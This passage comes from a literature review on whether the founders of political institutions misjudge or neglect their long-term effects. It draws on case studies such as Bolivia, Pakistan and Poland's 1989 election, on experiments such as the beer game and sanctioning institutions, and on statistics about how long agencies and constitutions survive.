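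Faguet extends the idea to cases where the sponsors do not care about the reform's public purpose. He mainly compares Bolivia and Pakistan, which decentralised at roughly the same time with opposite results. Bolivia's governing party, the MNR, was in long-term decline, and unelected elites in the east were calling for secession. The party responded by giving power to more than 300 municipalities with competitive elections, most of which it expected to win. Elected mayors would undercut the eastern elites' claim to speak for their region, so the MNR could achieve its selfish aim only if local democracy worked.

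The number of registered voters more than doubled, and local governments shifted public investment from large infrastructure to basic services. By 2008 the system had such firm support that President Evo Morales, then at the height of his power, could not reverse it.

Pakistan's military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, wanted to appear legitimate and to stay in office beyond the three years the Supreme Court had allowed him. His planners barred the existing parties from local elections and divided responsibilities among the levels of government in a way that few people could follow. The reform created tens of thousands of public jobs that depended on the regime, and the regime could expect the people who held them to support it in a coming plebiscite. The reform also made it hard for local politicians to build a following and challenge Musharraf. It did not last. After he fell in 2008, one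 of the new government's first acts was to close the local governments, and by Faguet's account nobody complained.

Faguet classes reforms as "designed to fail", "designed to succeed" or "feckless". Pakistan's decentralisation belongs to the first class, because a working version would have threatened the man who introduced it. So does Rwanda's 2008 switch to teaching in English. The government said English would help the economy, but few teachers spoke it and the government gave them no training. According to the study Faguet cites, the real purpose was to displace a French-speaking Hutu elite, and literacy fell.

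In a reform designed to succeed, such as Bolivia's, the sponsors' private goals align with their stated ones. Feckless reforms, probably the largest class, might have worked if anyone had seen them through. Venezuela passed a criminal code in 1998 that forbade the police to arrest people merely to investigate them. Opposition parties had supported such reforms partly to break the dominance of the two parties that had run the country since 1958. Those two parties had already lost their dominance by the time the code took effect, and the reformers did not bother to train the police in gathering evidence. Arrests fell by more than 80 per cent. The police turned to killing suspects instead, and killings rose from 100 to 200 a year to more than 1,000. Colombia made similar changes a few years later, paid for retraining, and saw little of this.

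If Faguet is right, the people in charge intended some of the results that observers call unintended and were indifferent to others. He compares sixteen reforms. In the six where the chosen means fitted the stated goal worst, the stated goal always failed and the private goal always succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the contributors chose cases to develop the idea and had to infer private goals that politicians had not announced. If they infer the goal from the reform's design, they cannot then use it to explain the design. The lack of training in Rwanda is useful evidence because it dates from the reform itself, but a government that was merely short of money might also have failed to provide training.

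The count also depends on when one measures success. Faguet lists Brexit as a case in which the private goal succeeded, because David Cameron promised a referendum to calm rebels in his own party. Cameron expected never to have to keep the promise, or to win the vote if he did. He lost the vote and resigned. His short horizon and mistaken forecast make this one of the better examples for Pierson's argument.

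The reforms designed to succeed support Pierson's argument even more strongly. Faguet lists four, all of which achieved their stated goals but left the reformers worse off. Uruguay's two traditional parties, for instance, introduced a second round in presidential elections so that they could unite against a rising left-wing party, the Frente Amplio. This worked in 1999, but after an economic crisis the Frente Amplio won the next election in the first round and then held the presidency through two more. In Bolivia, the MNR got the thriving local democracy it wanted, but the country's whole party system later collapsed. These results can be explained without a hidden motive. Faguet himself accepts that politicians can't control what happens once people use a working institution for their own purposes. Bednar, Faguet and Page, in *Three Models of Institutional Incongruity*, trace unintended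 results to policies that affect one another, to people who regroup around a new issue, and to the interaction between institutions and culture.

### Founders who pay now for later gains

Elected politicians sometimes impose costs today for benefits that arrive after they have left office. In *The Politics of When*, Jacobs (2008) asks when this happens and tests his answer on public pensions in Britain and the United States.

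Jacobs distinguishes two responses to a distant problem that can look equally far-sighted. A policy investment imposes a loss on people now to spare them a larger one later. Delayed redistribution imposes no loss now, because it moves the future loss onto somebody else. Only a policy investment is evidence that politicians will accept immediate losses. The rise in the American pension age that Jake Pickle got through Congress in 1983 is an example of delayed redistribution.

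Employers' associations and trade unions study pension forecasts, which most voters do not, and they have money and votes to offer at the next election. They can therefore act as the far-sighted principals that Pierson mentions. Jacobs adds that such groups would rather shift a future cost onto others than pay to reduce it. They accept an investment only when somebody can block them from shifting the cost, and politicians agree to it only when they have some protection from angry voters. Veto points, which usually make painful reform harder, can therefore make investment more likely.

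In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's government first proposed to phase out the state's earnings-related pension and require everyone to save through an employer's scheme or a personal one. The plan would have saved about £26 billion a year by 2033, but it would have immediately added 3 percentage points to the payroll taxes of firms with their own schemes. Employers opposed it even though they stood to gain in the long run. Without reform, the contributions they shared with workers would rise from 2 per cent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 per cent in 2033. Employers' allies controlled the government and the unions could not block anything, so it was easier to cut the pensions of people who would retire decades later, which is mostly what the 1986 law did.

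In the United States, neither business nor unions and pensioners could shift the burden of funding Social Security onto the other side. In 1977 business groups and their allies in Congress stopped Democrats from using general taxes to support the programme, while unions and pensioners' organisations stopped cuts in benefits. Congress then raised payroll taxes for both workers and employers. This was the country's largest peacetime tax increase up to that time, worth more than 0.4 per cent of GDP a year in the first four years. A second stalemate in 1983 led to another round of early tax increases and benefit cuts, worth over half a per cent of GDP.

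The pension fund was close to running out of money both times, so these laws may simply have been responses to an emergency. Jacobs reasonably replies that the emergencies explain why Congress acted but not why it chose an investment, which neither side had wanted. But a politician who cared only about next year's pension payments would also have needed money quickly, so the American cases don't fully separate patience from necessity.

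Jacobs tests the emergency explanation against Canada, a cleaner case. In 1997 the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions to the Canada Pension Plan from about 6 per cent of earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, although actuaries did not expect the plan's reserve to run out until about 2015. Politicians accepted higher contributions during their own terms of office to deal with a shortfall nearly two decades away. If governments do this even occasionally, short horizons are only a tendency.

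The same evidence gives much stronger support to Pierson's point about misjudgment. The 1977 law was supposed to remove the deficit for fifty years, but by 1982 the fund was in trouble again because the economy had done worse than expected. The 1983 law was supposed to keep the system solvent until 2060, but in 2025 the programme's trustees expected its combined funds to run out in 2034. Pensions are also unusually easy to forecast, since actuaries publish long-range projections and most future pensioners are already alive. Founders of a court or a regulator have no comparable information.

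Records from the founding and from later decades should look different depending on which of these theories is right.

| Theory | At the founding | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pierson's argument | Little discussion of distant effects, or wrong forecasts of them | Rules stay but have effects the founders did not want |
| Rational design | More escape clauses and end dates where uncertainty is greater | Members use them, and the original purpose survives |
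| Insurance | Strong courts where no party is sure of winning | Courts protect founders who have lost office |
| Veil of uncertainty | Fairer rules where these are general, long-lasting or slow to start | No group gains consistently at the others' expense |
| Intended failure | Sponsors or opponents leave out powers, money or training that the stated goal needs | The stated goal fails and the private goal succeeds |
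| Long-term investment | Early costs where groups cannot shift the burden and voters are unlikely to punish | Gains arrive roughly as forecast |

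## Experiments on choosing rules and foreseeing their effects

Archives seldom show whether the founders of a failed institution misjudged it or privately wanted it to fail. Experiments partly avoid this problem because researchers set the payoffs and so know which rule would leave the subjects best off. They can also ask subjects what they expect others to do.

### Voting for the worse game

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects*, tested their suspicion that voters misjudge a proposed rule by assuming that everyone will keep behaving as before. Such voters will oppose a rule that directly harms them, even if it would improve other people's behaviour so much that everyone gained.

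The subjects voted on which of two games to play. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The other game directly reduced the players' payoffs but made cooperation worthwhile. In an invented example where the only difference between the games is a fine of 3 for defecting, a person might vote for the wrong game.

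| What the players do | Prisoner's dilemma | With a fine for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 10 each | 10 each |
| One defects | 12 for the defector, 2 for the other | 9 for the defector, 2 for the other |
| Both defect | 4 each | 1 each |

Without the fine, both players defect and get 4. With it, each player does better by cooperating, getting 10 instead of 9 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 1 if the other defects. Both therefore cooperate and get 10, and nobody pays the fine. But the fine doesn't raise either player's payoff if their choices stay the same. A voter who expects both players to keep defecting therefore expects the payoff to fall from 4 to 1, and votes against the fine.

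Most subjects in the experiment voted against the better game. They underestimated how much a new rule would change other people's behaviour, and the researchers concluded that this error helped cause their votes.

The subjects overlooked an indirect effect, a reaction that would have come within minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people foresee distant effects less well than near ones. In practice, indirect effects are often also distant, because people can take years to adapt to a law. The subjects were also voters rather than founders. A politician who understood the better rule might still lose an election by proposing it, and the bad law would then result from both the voters' misjudgment and the politician's short horizon.

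In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) had subjects choose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would have made them better off, and varied the design of the reform. When it worked like a tax on harmful behaviour, only 27.5 per cent voted for it. They also tested what they call priority policies, whose incentives make a reform attractive even to a voter who wrongly predicts how others will adapt. Adding such incentives to the tax raised support to 41.7 per cent, and a reform that relied on them alone got 70 per cent. Most of the increase came from subjects with mistaken beliefs. Founders may therefore be able to win support for a good rule without correcting anyone's forecast, though a sponsor could presumably make a bad rule attractive in the same way.

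### Orders already on their way

Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied how people make decisions whose effects are delayed. His subjects ran a simulated supply chain, usually called the beer game, in which a retailer orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Orders take several weeks of game time to arrive. Customer demand rises once, early in the game, and then stays level. The subjects nevertheless ran out of stock, ordered far too much, and then had to pay to store the surplus, so their costs were many times higher than necessary.

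Sterman found that subjects took too little account of orders they had already placed. A shopkeeper making this mistake might be 12 crates short and order 12 extra. Deliveries take three weeks, so she is still 12 short in each of the next two weeks and orders 12 more each time. In total, 36 extra crates arrive to fill a gap of 12. Many of Sterman's subjects blamed erratic customers for the swings in stock, although they had largely caused the swings themselves.

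Lawmakers can make the same mistake if they pass a second law because the first has not worked yet. Other experiments of the period also found that people decide badly when effects are delayed or indirect, sometimes worse than if they had followed a simple rule of thumb. Sterman's experiment is therefore better evidence that delay itself causes misjudgment than the voting games are. But his subjects were managing stock under fixed rules they had no say in. Each also saw only one part of the supply chain, which excuses some of the error.

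### Moving to a better institution

People who misjudge a rule might still correct the mistake after living with it. The best-known experiment on this is by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (*Science*, 2006). *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication in seven European laboratories, using the original software and instructions.

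Twelve people play a game for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chooses between a sanctioning group, whose members can reward and punish one another, and a group without sanctions. Each player then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into the group's pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally among the group's members. In a group of twelve, a player who puts in one token gets back about 0.13 of a token, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Everyone then receives another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can spend on one another after seeing who contributed what. Each token spent on a reward gives its target one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three away.

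If all twelve join the same group and nobody contributes, each ends the round with 40 tokens. If everyone contributes everything and nobody spends on sanctions, each ends with 52.

Of the 84 subjects in the original experiment, 63 per cent began in the group without sanctions. By the last round, 93 per cent were in the sanctioning group, where they earned an average of 51 tokens, against 42 in the other. The subjects appear to have misjudged the institution at first and then learned better.

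The replication had 1,008 subjects, 144 in each laboratory.

| Experiment | Chose sanctions, first round | Chose sanctions, last round | Average earnings in last round, with and without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37% | 93% | 51.4 and 41.9 |
| Bologna | 59% | 81% | 48.0 and 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 55% | 88% | 50.6 and 42.0 |
| Oxford | 57% | 64% | 42.6 and 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 56% | 92% | 49.1 and 41.3 |
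| Valencia | 69% | 92% | 45.3 and 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 53% | 83% | 45.8 and 41.4 |
| Zurich | 60% | 97% | 50.1 and 41.2 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, mainly because the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance. The sanctioning group still earned more in both places.

The initial aversion to sanctions did not reappear, however. In every laboratory a majority chose the sanctioning group in the first round, though the majority was statistically significant only in Valencia and Zurich. The claim that people initially avoid such an institution therefore depends on 84 subjects in one laboratory.

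The original finding that the sanctioning group did badly at first and pulled ahead later held up everywhere, and it matters more for Pierson's argument. In the first round, members of the sanctioning group earned between 33 and 36 tokens on average, while people in the other group earned about 44, because punishing others used up tokens and contributions had not yet risen. In most laboratories the sanctioning group was clearly ahead after about the fifth round, but in Valencia only after the tenth. Anyone who had to choose permanently after three rounds, based on the evidence so far, would have chosen the worse institution.

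Subjects in the experiment could change groups every round at no cost, and the screen showed them the average earnings in both groups. Citizens can rarely switch like this, and thirty national elections held every four years would take 120 years. The governments that moved intellectual property from one international organisation to another were more like the subjects, because both organisations already existed and the governments could compare them.

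Lo Iacono and colleagues point out that the original numbers were rather arbitrary. Nobody knows how expensive punishment could become before the sanctioning group lost its advantage, or whether the result would hold in much larger groups. They also warn against applying the result to places with different cultural traditions.

### Leaving something for the next group

The subjects in these games lived with the results of their own choices, but founders often leave the results to later generations, who can neither reward nor punish them. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) presents a game designed around this difficulty.

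Five people, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or less, the pool refills for the next generation. If it takes more, the pool does not refill and all later generations get nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow. A selfish player takes 20, because leaving units in the pool benefits only later generations.

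When subjects decided individually, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer, which is a fair share, but in most groups a minority emptied the pool. Of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still full. Two were left for the third generation and none for the fourth.

The researchers then let each generation vote. Everyone proposed an amount, and all five received the median, or middle, proposal. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting also worked fairly well when the researchers lowered the chance of a further generation to 60 per cent, or allowed each generation to take only 30 units.

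Voting helps partly because it lets a majority of cooperators preserve the pool even when some members are selfish. Suppose that in a group of five, each cooperative person takes or proposes 10 units and each selfish person 20. Without voting, one selfish person is enough to empty the pool, so it survives only if all five are cooperative. If 68 per cent of people are cooperative, this happens about 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵). With voting, the pool survives if at least three of the five are cooperative, which happens about 81 per cent of the time.

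An 81 per cent chance of surviving each generation gives only about a 4 per cent chance of surviving fifteen in a row. The share of cooperators also rose, to 88 per cent, when people voted. On the same assumptions, this raises the chance of surviving one generation to nearly 99 per cent and of surviving fifteen to about 80 per cent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people will restrain themselves only if others do too, and that a binding vote assures them that nobody in their group will take more. In a post on the Practical Ethics blog, the researchers left open whether voting made people feel more responsible for the future or merely gave confidence to those who already did.

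The vote has to bind everyone. In another version, three of the five were bound by a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. The researchers simulated longer sequences by drawing repeatedly on subjects' actual decisions. After fifteen generations, 84 per cent of the pools survived when the vote bound all five, but only 1.5 per cent when it bound three.

This counts against any claim that founders neglect the future simply because people are selfish or impatient. Most subjects were willing to give something up for strangers who would come later, and whether they succeeded depended on the rule for combining their decisions. But the experimenters chose that rule, so the results don't show whether a group would adopt median voting if its selfish members could argue against it.

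Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, made the game somewhat more realistic. A generation could safely take 40 units, but the researchers told some subjects only that the limit lay between 30 and 50. Voting still preserved the pool much more often than individual decisions did, and uncertainty about the limit made little difference. This supports the earlier result, although one researcher worked on both experiments. The uncertainty was also mild compared with what the founders of Canada faced over hospitals.

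The 415 subjects were online workers who earned 5 cents for each unit they took. A fair share of 8 units paid 40 cents and the maximum of 20 paid a dollar, so taking the fair share to protect the next generation cost a subject 60 cents. Balmford and colleagues argue that the size of the stakes seems to have little effect on how people play such games, but one of the studies they cite for this tested stakes of one dollar. A minister who risks losing office to benefit people not yet born stands to lose much more.

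The subjects also voted directly on how much to take, whereas most founders act on behalf of others. Balmford and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment by Manfred Milinski and others in which elected representatives made the decisions, and cooperation fell. Since Pierson blames elections for politicians' short horizons, that result is closer to his argument than the success of direct voting is.

### Impatience or distrust

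Voters who judge politicians on recent results may be impatient, or they may doubt that a promised benefit will ever arrive. A credible commitment could reassure distrustful voters but would not sway impatient ones.

Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tried to separate the two explanations by asking Americans about Social Security in two waves of a survey in 2008. The respondents resembled those of a leading national election survey in age and other characteristics, so the sample was much broader than the usual group of students.

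All respondents read about a reform that would slightly raise taxes and trim benefits now to prevent much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some, chosen at random, read that the crisis would come in five years without reform, while the rest read that it would come in 40. The researchers measured support with three questions, including whether the respondent would be willing to pay the costs.

Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support for a reform was nearly 20 per cent higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was more distant. But the delay mattered only to respondents who had little trust in government. Those who trusted it were about as willing to pay for a benefit in 40 years as for one in five. Telling some respondents that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" also made the delay matter considerably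 less to them. Jacobs and Matthews found little sign that people cared less about the future as such or worried that they would be dead by then.

The bookkeeping result is the stronger evidence because the researchers randomly chose who read the reassurance. They could not randomly assign trust, and people who trust the government may differ from others in many ways. The reform's yearly cost also appears to have been the same in both versions, so people in the 40-year version would have paid for much longer before gaining anything. Even a patient, trusting person might reasonably like that less. But this can't be the whole explanation, since trusting respondents faced the same costs and hardly minded the delay.

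A later survey experiment asked people about policies whose rewards would come only after several electoral terms. Respondents slightly preferred earlier rewards, but the effect of delay did not depend on their political trust. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* warns that standard survey questions tend not to separate a dislike of waiting from a dislike of risk. Both survey experiments indicate that voters are less impatient than many people assume, but it remains unclear how much of their impatience comes from distrust.

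If Jacobs and Matthews are right, some voters seem to have short horizons because they doubt that later governments will keep their promises. A voter may care a great deal about 2050 but expect, perhaps correctly, that a later government will spend the pension fund on something else. In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment if the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. They also preferred to have their local government, rather than Congress, oversee infrastructure spending. These survey responses to proposals don't show that voters would reward a politician who actually raised the taxes.

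### Knowing the payoffs in advance

Experimenters usually explain the rules and payoffs before anyone decides, and Balmford and colleagues made every subject pass a comprehension test. Subjects in the voting games therefore had a complete description of the situation and still overlooked other people's reactions. Real founders have no such description, so in this respect the experiments may underestimate how common misjudgment is.

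Real founders also have some advantages, since they can take months over a decision, consult experts and study what happened in other countries. A constitutional lawyer may be better than a student volunteer at guessing how parties will exploit an electoral law, but may also be more confident in a wrong guess. Experiments on students or online workers can't show which tendency is stronger.

Experiments in which people choose between two ready-made games leave out most of the work of founding an institution. Participants don't draft clauses or bargain over their wording, and no one has to live under the rules for decades after the people who wrote them have gone.

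## Statistical studies of many laws, agencies, constitutions and treaties

Agencies and constitutions can last for generations, while an experiment is over within hours, so researchers have to count real cases to find out what usually becomes of these institutions. Most of their studies cover only one of the four links, and some links are much easier to count than others.

### Voters, disasters and the next election

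If voters judge politicians on recent results, they should reward a government more for help after a flood than for preventing one. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every county, it compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending there in the three years before the election, separating disaster relief, such as payments for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. To stop loyal counties from distorting the result, it looked at how each county's vote changed as federal spending there changed, and allowed for national swings.

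Spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, and overall it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Disaster preparedness appears to have been a good use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending an extra $6.7 million on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by $49.4 million, or about $7 for each dollar. Flood defences keep working for years, so they put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar after allowing for interest and wear. The margin of error is wide, and the saving in the first cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. Additional projects may also return less than the average one. Even the low figure is a good return,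 but from 1985 to 2004 the government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with about $3 billion a year on relief.

Healy and Malhotra's own checks suggest that impatience doesn't explain why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Voters gave no reward even for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. The results for relief also changed little whether the researchers counted spending over three years or only in the last year before the election. They depended instead on who received the money. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won none, so voters may simply like receiving cheques. The study couldn't test whether they would also reward a cheque for preparing, because preparedness money seldom goes to individuals.

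Voters may also not know what prevention is worth. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in which people opposed such spending because they were uninformed or misinformed about its benefits, not because they lacked personal experience with disasters.

Voters reward disaster relief but not prevention, and the reason hardly matters to a president seeking re-election. But governments decide on disaster spending year by year, so the study is mainly evidence about the pressure on politicians, and less about what they do when they write lasting rules.

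### Italian laws in short parliaments

In *From Weber to Kafka*, Gratton, Guiso and colleagues (2021) studied the text of 75,865 Italian laws from 1948 to 2016. They suspected that politicians pass reforms partly to look competent. A useless reform will embarrass the politician behind it once officials carry it out, but if the politician's term is short or the bureaucracy is slow, voters may not find out in time.

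The researchers turned this into a mathematical model, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose half of all politicians are competent, and half of the competent ones have a good reform to offer. If officials have more than a two-thirds chance of carrying out a reform before the term ends, incompetent politicians pass nothing because the risk of exposure is too high. If the chance is one half, about 17 per cent of incompetent politicians pass a useless reform, and if it is one fifth, about 39 per cent do. These extra laws slow the bureaucracy down, which makes bluffing safer in the next parliament, so a few unstable years can do lasting damage.

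Italy went through such a period when the Cold War ended. The Christian Democrats had led almost every government since 1948, partly because the large Communist Party could not govern in a NATO country. Then the old parties collapsed, and politicians could no longer count on long careers. Gratton and colleagues date the start of this change to the parliament elected in 1987.

| Measure | Before | After |
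|---|---|---|
| Expected career of a member of parliament | 11.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Bills introduced by members per day | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Words of new law per quarter | 261,000 | 475,000 |
| Pages per law | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| References to other laws per 1,000 words | 6.2 | 11.7 |

A before-and-after comparison of Italy can mislead, because many other things changed there at the same time. The European single market, for example, required member states to pass many new laws. But Germany, which had stable politics, was under the same obligation, and its output of laws showed no clear break. Italian laws may have grown longer for a simpler reason, also mentioned by the researchers, which is that weak governments packed unrelated matters into one bill so that they would face fewer votes they might lose.

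Their comparison of individual politicians is more convincing. It covers seven parliaments, of which three ended after two years and four ran for the full five. The researchers used members' labour-market earnings as a rough measure of competence. In the short parliaments, the less competent members introduced 18 per cent more bills, passed 30 per cent more laws and were more likely to win re-election. The theory predicts this, but seven parliaments is a small sample, and earnings are a poor guide to whether someone can write a good law.

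Claudio Michelacci, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that politicians now behave as if they were always campaigning, and pass laws to give the impression that they are fixing problems. If he is right, these politicians have very short horizons but make no great mistakes, because they want credit for being active and they get it. The study measures the quality of laws by their drafting, such as the length of their sentences, so it can't show how many of the laws later had effects that lawmakers didn't want.

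### Parties that misjudge their voters

Misjudgment is easier to detect in the choice of electoral rules, because nearly every party wants seats and anyone can count them after the election. "Strategic Fools", a 2005 article by Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman, examined parties that chose electoral rules in new democracies, in Western Europe in the early twentieth century and in Eastern Europe after 1989. The parties were trying to win as many seats as possible, but they knew too little about how people would vote and often picked rules that hurt them.

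A well-known mistake of this kind was the electoral law that Poland's Communist government negotiated in early 1989 with Solidarity, the trade union that led the opposition. The law reserved 299 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, for the Communists and their allied parties, and let other candidates compete for the remaining 161. It also provided for a free election to a new Senate of 100 members. Warsaw and Katowice would each elect three senators, and every other province two, by majority vote.

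Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the Sejm and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Neither side had expected such a lopsided result, according to *Solidarity Comes to Power*, from the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Public Seminar's *The People's Vote That Ended Communism* notes that many expected a mixed result. Kaminski's *How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (1999) argues that the Communist Party accepted the elections only because it greatly overestimated its own support.

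The reserved seats should still have kept the government in power, but the Communists had misjudged their allies as well as the voters. The Communist Party held only 173 of these seats, and two allied parties held 103. The allies began to waver after the landslide and went over to Solidarity that summer. Solidarity and the two parties together had 264 seats, more than the 231 needed for a majority, and Solidarity's Tadeusz Mazowiecki became prime minister.

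Kaminski argues that both sides could have accepted a different law, the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates and a candidate who reaches a set quota of votes wins a seat. Surplus votes pass to the voters' next choices. In a two-seat district the quota is just over a third of the votes, since no more than two candidates can reach it.

The table below applies this system to the Senate. The vote shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that the Communists have the same support everywhere and that all voters stay loyal to one side.

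| Rule for the 100 Senate seats | Communist seats with 30% of votes | With 35% | With 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, actual districts | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Transferable vote, actual districts | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Transferable vote, ten-seat districts | 30 | 30 | 60 |

A party that confidently expects 55 per cent of the vote will prefer majority voting, which would give it every seat. But if it wins only 35 per cent, majority voting leaves it with none, while the transferable vote would have given it almost half the Senate. A party that thought the two results equally likely would expect an average of 50 seats under either rule, but with far less risk under the transferable vote. This is the logic of Ginsburg's insurance theory. The Communists passed up this protection because they didn't think they needed it.

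The table also shows that with 30 per cent of the vote, the transferable vote would have helped the party little unless the districts had been larger. No rule for the Senate could have forced the allied parties in the Sejm to stay loyal, though a milder defeat might have made them less eager to leave. The party also campaigned badly. Przystanek Historia's *June elections the swan song of the Polish communism* describes how it put up unknown candidates who competed with one another, some of whom tried to hide their party membership.

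The timing is awkward for Pierson's argument because the Communists seriously misjudged the near future. The two sides signed their agreement in April, and the Communists failed to predict how Poland would vote in June. Poland replaced the electoral law before the next election in 1991, but its effects lasted much longer because the Communists could not regain power by changing the law back.

The former Communists' opponents soon made a mistake too. After the 1991 election filled the Sejm with small parties, a parliament in which Solidarity's successors were strong passed a law in 1993 that denied seats to parties with less than 5 per cent of the vote. Many of the right-wing parties descended from Solidarity then failed to unite and fell below the threshold. The former Communists came first in that year's election, with about 20 per cent of the vote and 37 per cent of the seats.

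In a survey of electoral systems, Kaminski (2026) concludes that their rules frequently have unexpected results because parties and voters adapt to them, but this conclusion does not give a rate. He also warns that it is hard to prove what a rule has caused. Parties choose the rules, so countries with different electoral systems usually had different parties to begin with.

### How long agencies survive

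Persistence is easier to measure, since the start and end of an institution are usually on record. Many political scientists long believed that government agencies rarely disappear. The main evidence came from Herbert Kaufman, who found that only 27 of the American agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973.

Comparing a list of agencies from 1923 with one from 1973 misses every agency that was founded and closed between those years. If a government founds 100 agencies in 1930 and closes 80 of them by 1970, the comparison will include the 20 survivors and none of the closures. This mistake, called survivorship bias, makes institutions look more durable than they are.

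*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) traced US government agencies from their founding. It covered all 426 that the United States Government Manual, which has an appendix of abolished agencies, listed as created between 1946 and 1997, except advisory boards and a few other types. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. That is 59 per cent, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports, although Lewis's article gives 62 per cent.

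Even that percentage is hard to interpret, because some of the survivors were only a year or two old. A yearly risk is more useful. Lewis's agencies existed for a total of about 6,500 years, so 251 closures amount to just under 4 per cent a year. If the risk were the same at every age, 85 per cent of agencies would survive four years, 45 per cent twenty years, and 14 per cent fifty years.

An agency's risk of being closed changes as it ages. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk does not fall steadily, contrary to the economist Anthony Downs's prediction. They suggested that politicians need time to learn about an agency before they decide to close it.

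Learning may explain when agencies close, but politics explains much of which ones close. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of closing rises by about two-thirds when the president belongs to a different party from the president who was in office when it was founded. The risk more than triples when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress at the founding and the other party later controls both. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order.

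In Britain, government agencies that missed their performance targets between 1989 and 2012 were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements did no better. These closures are therefore poor evidence that governments correct their mistakes. The findings fit Pierson's doubts about learning in politics fairly well, although the agencies were less durable than his argument might suggest.

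Lewis's findings cast more doubt on Terry Moe's idea that politicians can protect an agency from their successors by making it independent, because independence may not help much if the successors can abolish the agency. Lewis left open whether independent agencies last longer than others.

An agency's work often continues after the agency is abolished. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it set up the Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining duties. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it had lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if many of the staff were still doing similar work elsewhere. Measuring how long government activities last, rather than the organisations that carry them out, would give a much higher figure.

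### How long constitutions survive

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that most constitutions don't last much longer than agencies, even though they are harder to change. Summaries of the book disagree on how long constitutions last. The publisher's description says that only half live more than nine years, while a summary from the University of Illinois, where Elkins and colleagues began the project, says nineteen. The Illinois News Bureau quoted Ginsburg as saying that there was "a lot of infant mortality", and gave an average lifespan of 16 years for some 760 constitutions.

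Part of the disagreement may come from how people treat constitutions that are still in force. Leaving them out excludes the American constitution and most of the other old ones, which makes the typical lifespan look too short. Counting their current age as their full lifespan has the same effect. Statisticians usually avoid this problem by estimating the risk of ending at each age, as Lewis did for agencies. Elkins explains this risk by comparing it to the risk of divorce in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions Like Marriage* (2009).

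The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted have lasted 100 years. But many of the 900 could not have lasted that long by 2014, because dozens of countries became independent only after the Second World War.

Wars and political crises often end constitutions, and *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) describes ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat. The founders' design also affects how long a constitution lasts. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's has lasted since 1814 mainly because it is easy to amend. If they are right, a constitution can persist without being hard to change. An easily amended constitution may last longer than a rigid one, but it will keep fewer of its original clauses. Conversely, a country can adopt a new constitution and copy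 most of the old one into it.

These figures don't fit the idea that institutions are almost permanent, but an institution with a typical life of less than twenty years can still have many effects that its founders never considered. If a president thinks only about the next four years, about 85 per cent of new agencies will outlast that horizon, and nearly half will still exist after twenty years.

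### Rules that are supposed to end

Founders who distrust their own forecasts can put an end date on a rule. In "Contracting around International Uncertainty" (2005), Barbara Koremenos, a proponent of the rational-design theory of treaties, tested whether states do this. Her random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations avoids the usual bias towards famous ones. States were more likely to limit an agreement's term and allow for renegotiation when they were more uncertain about how it would turn out. The study doesn't show how often they then renegotiated.

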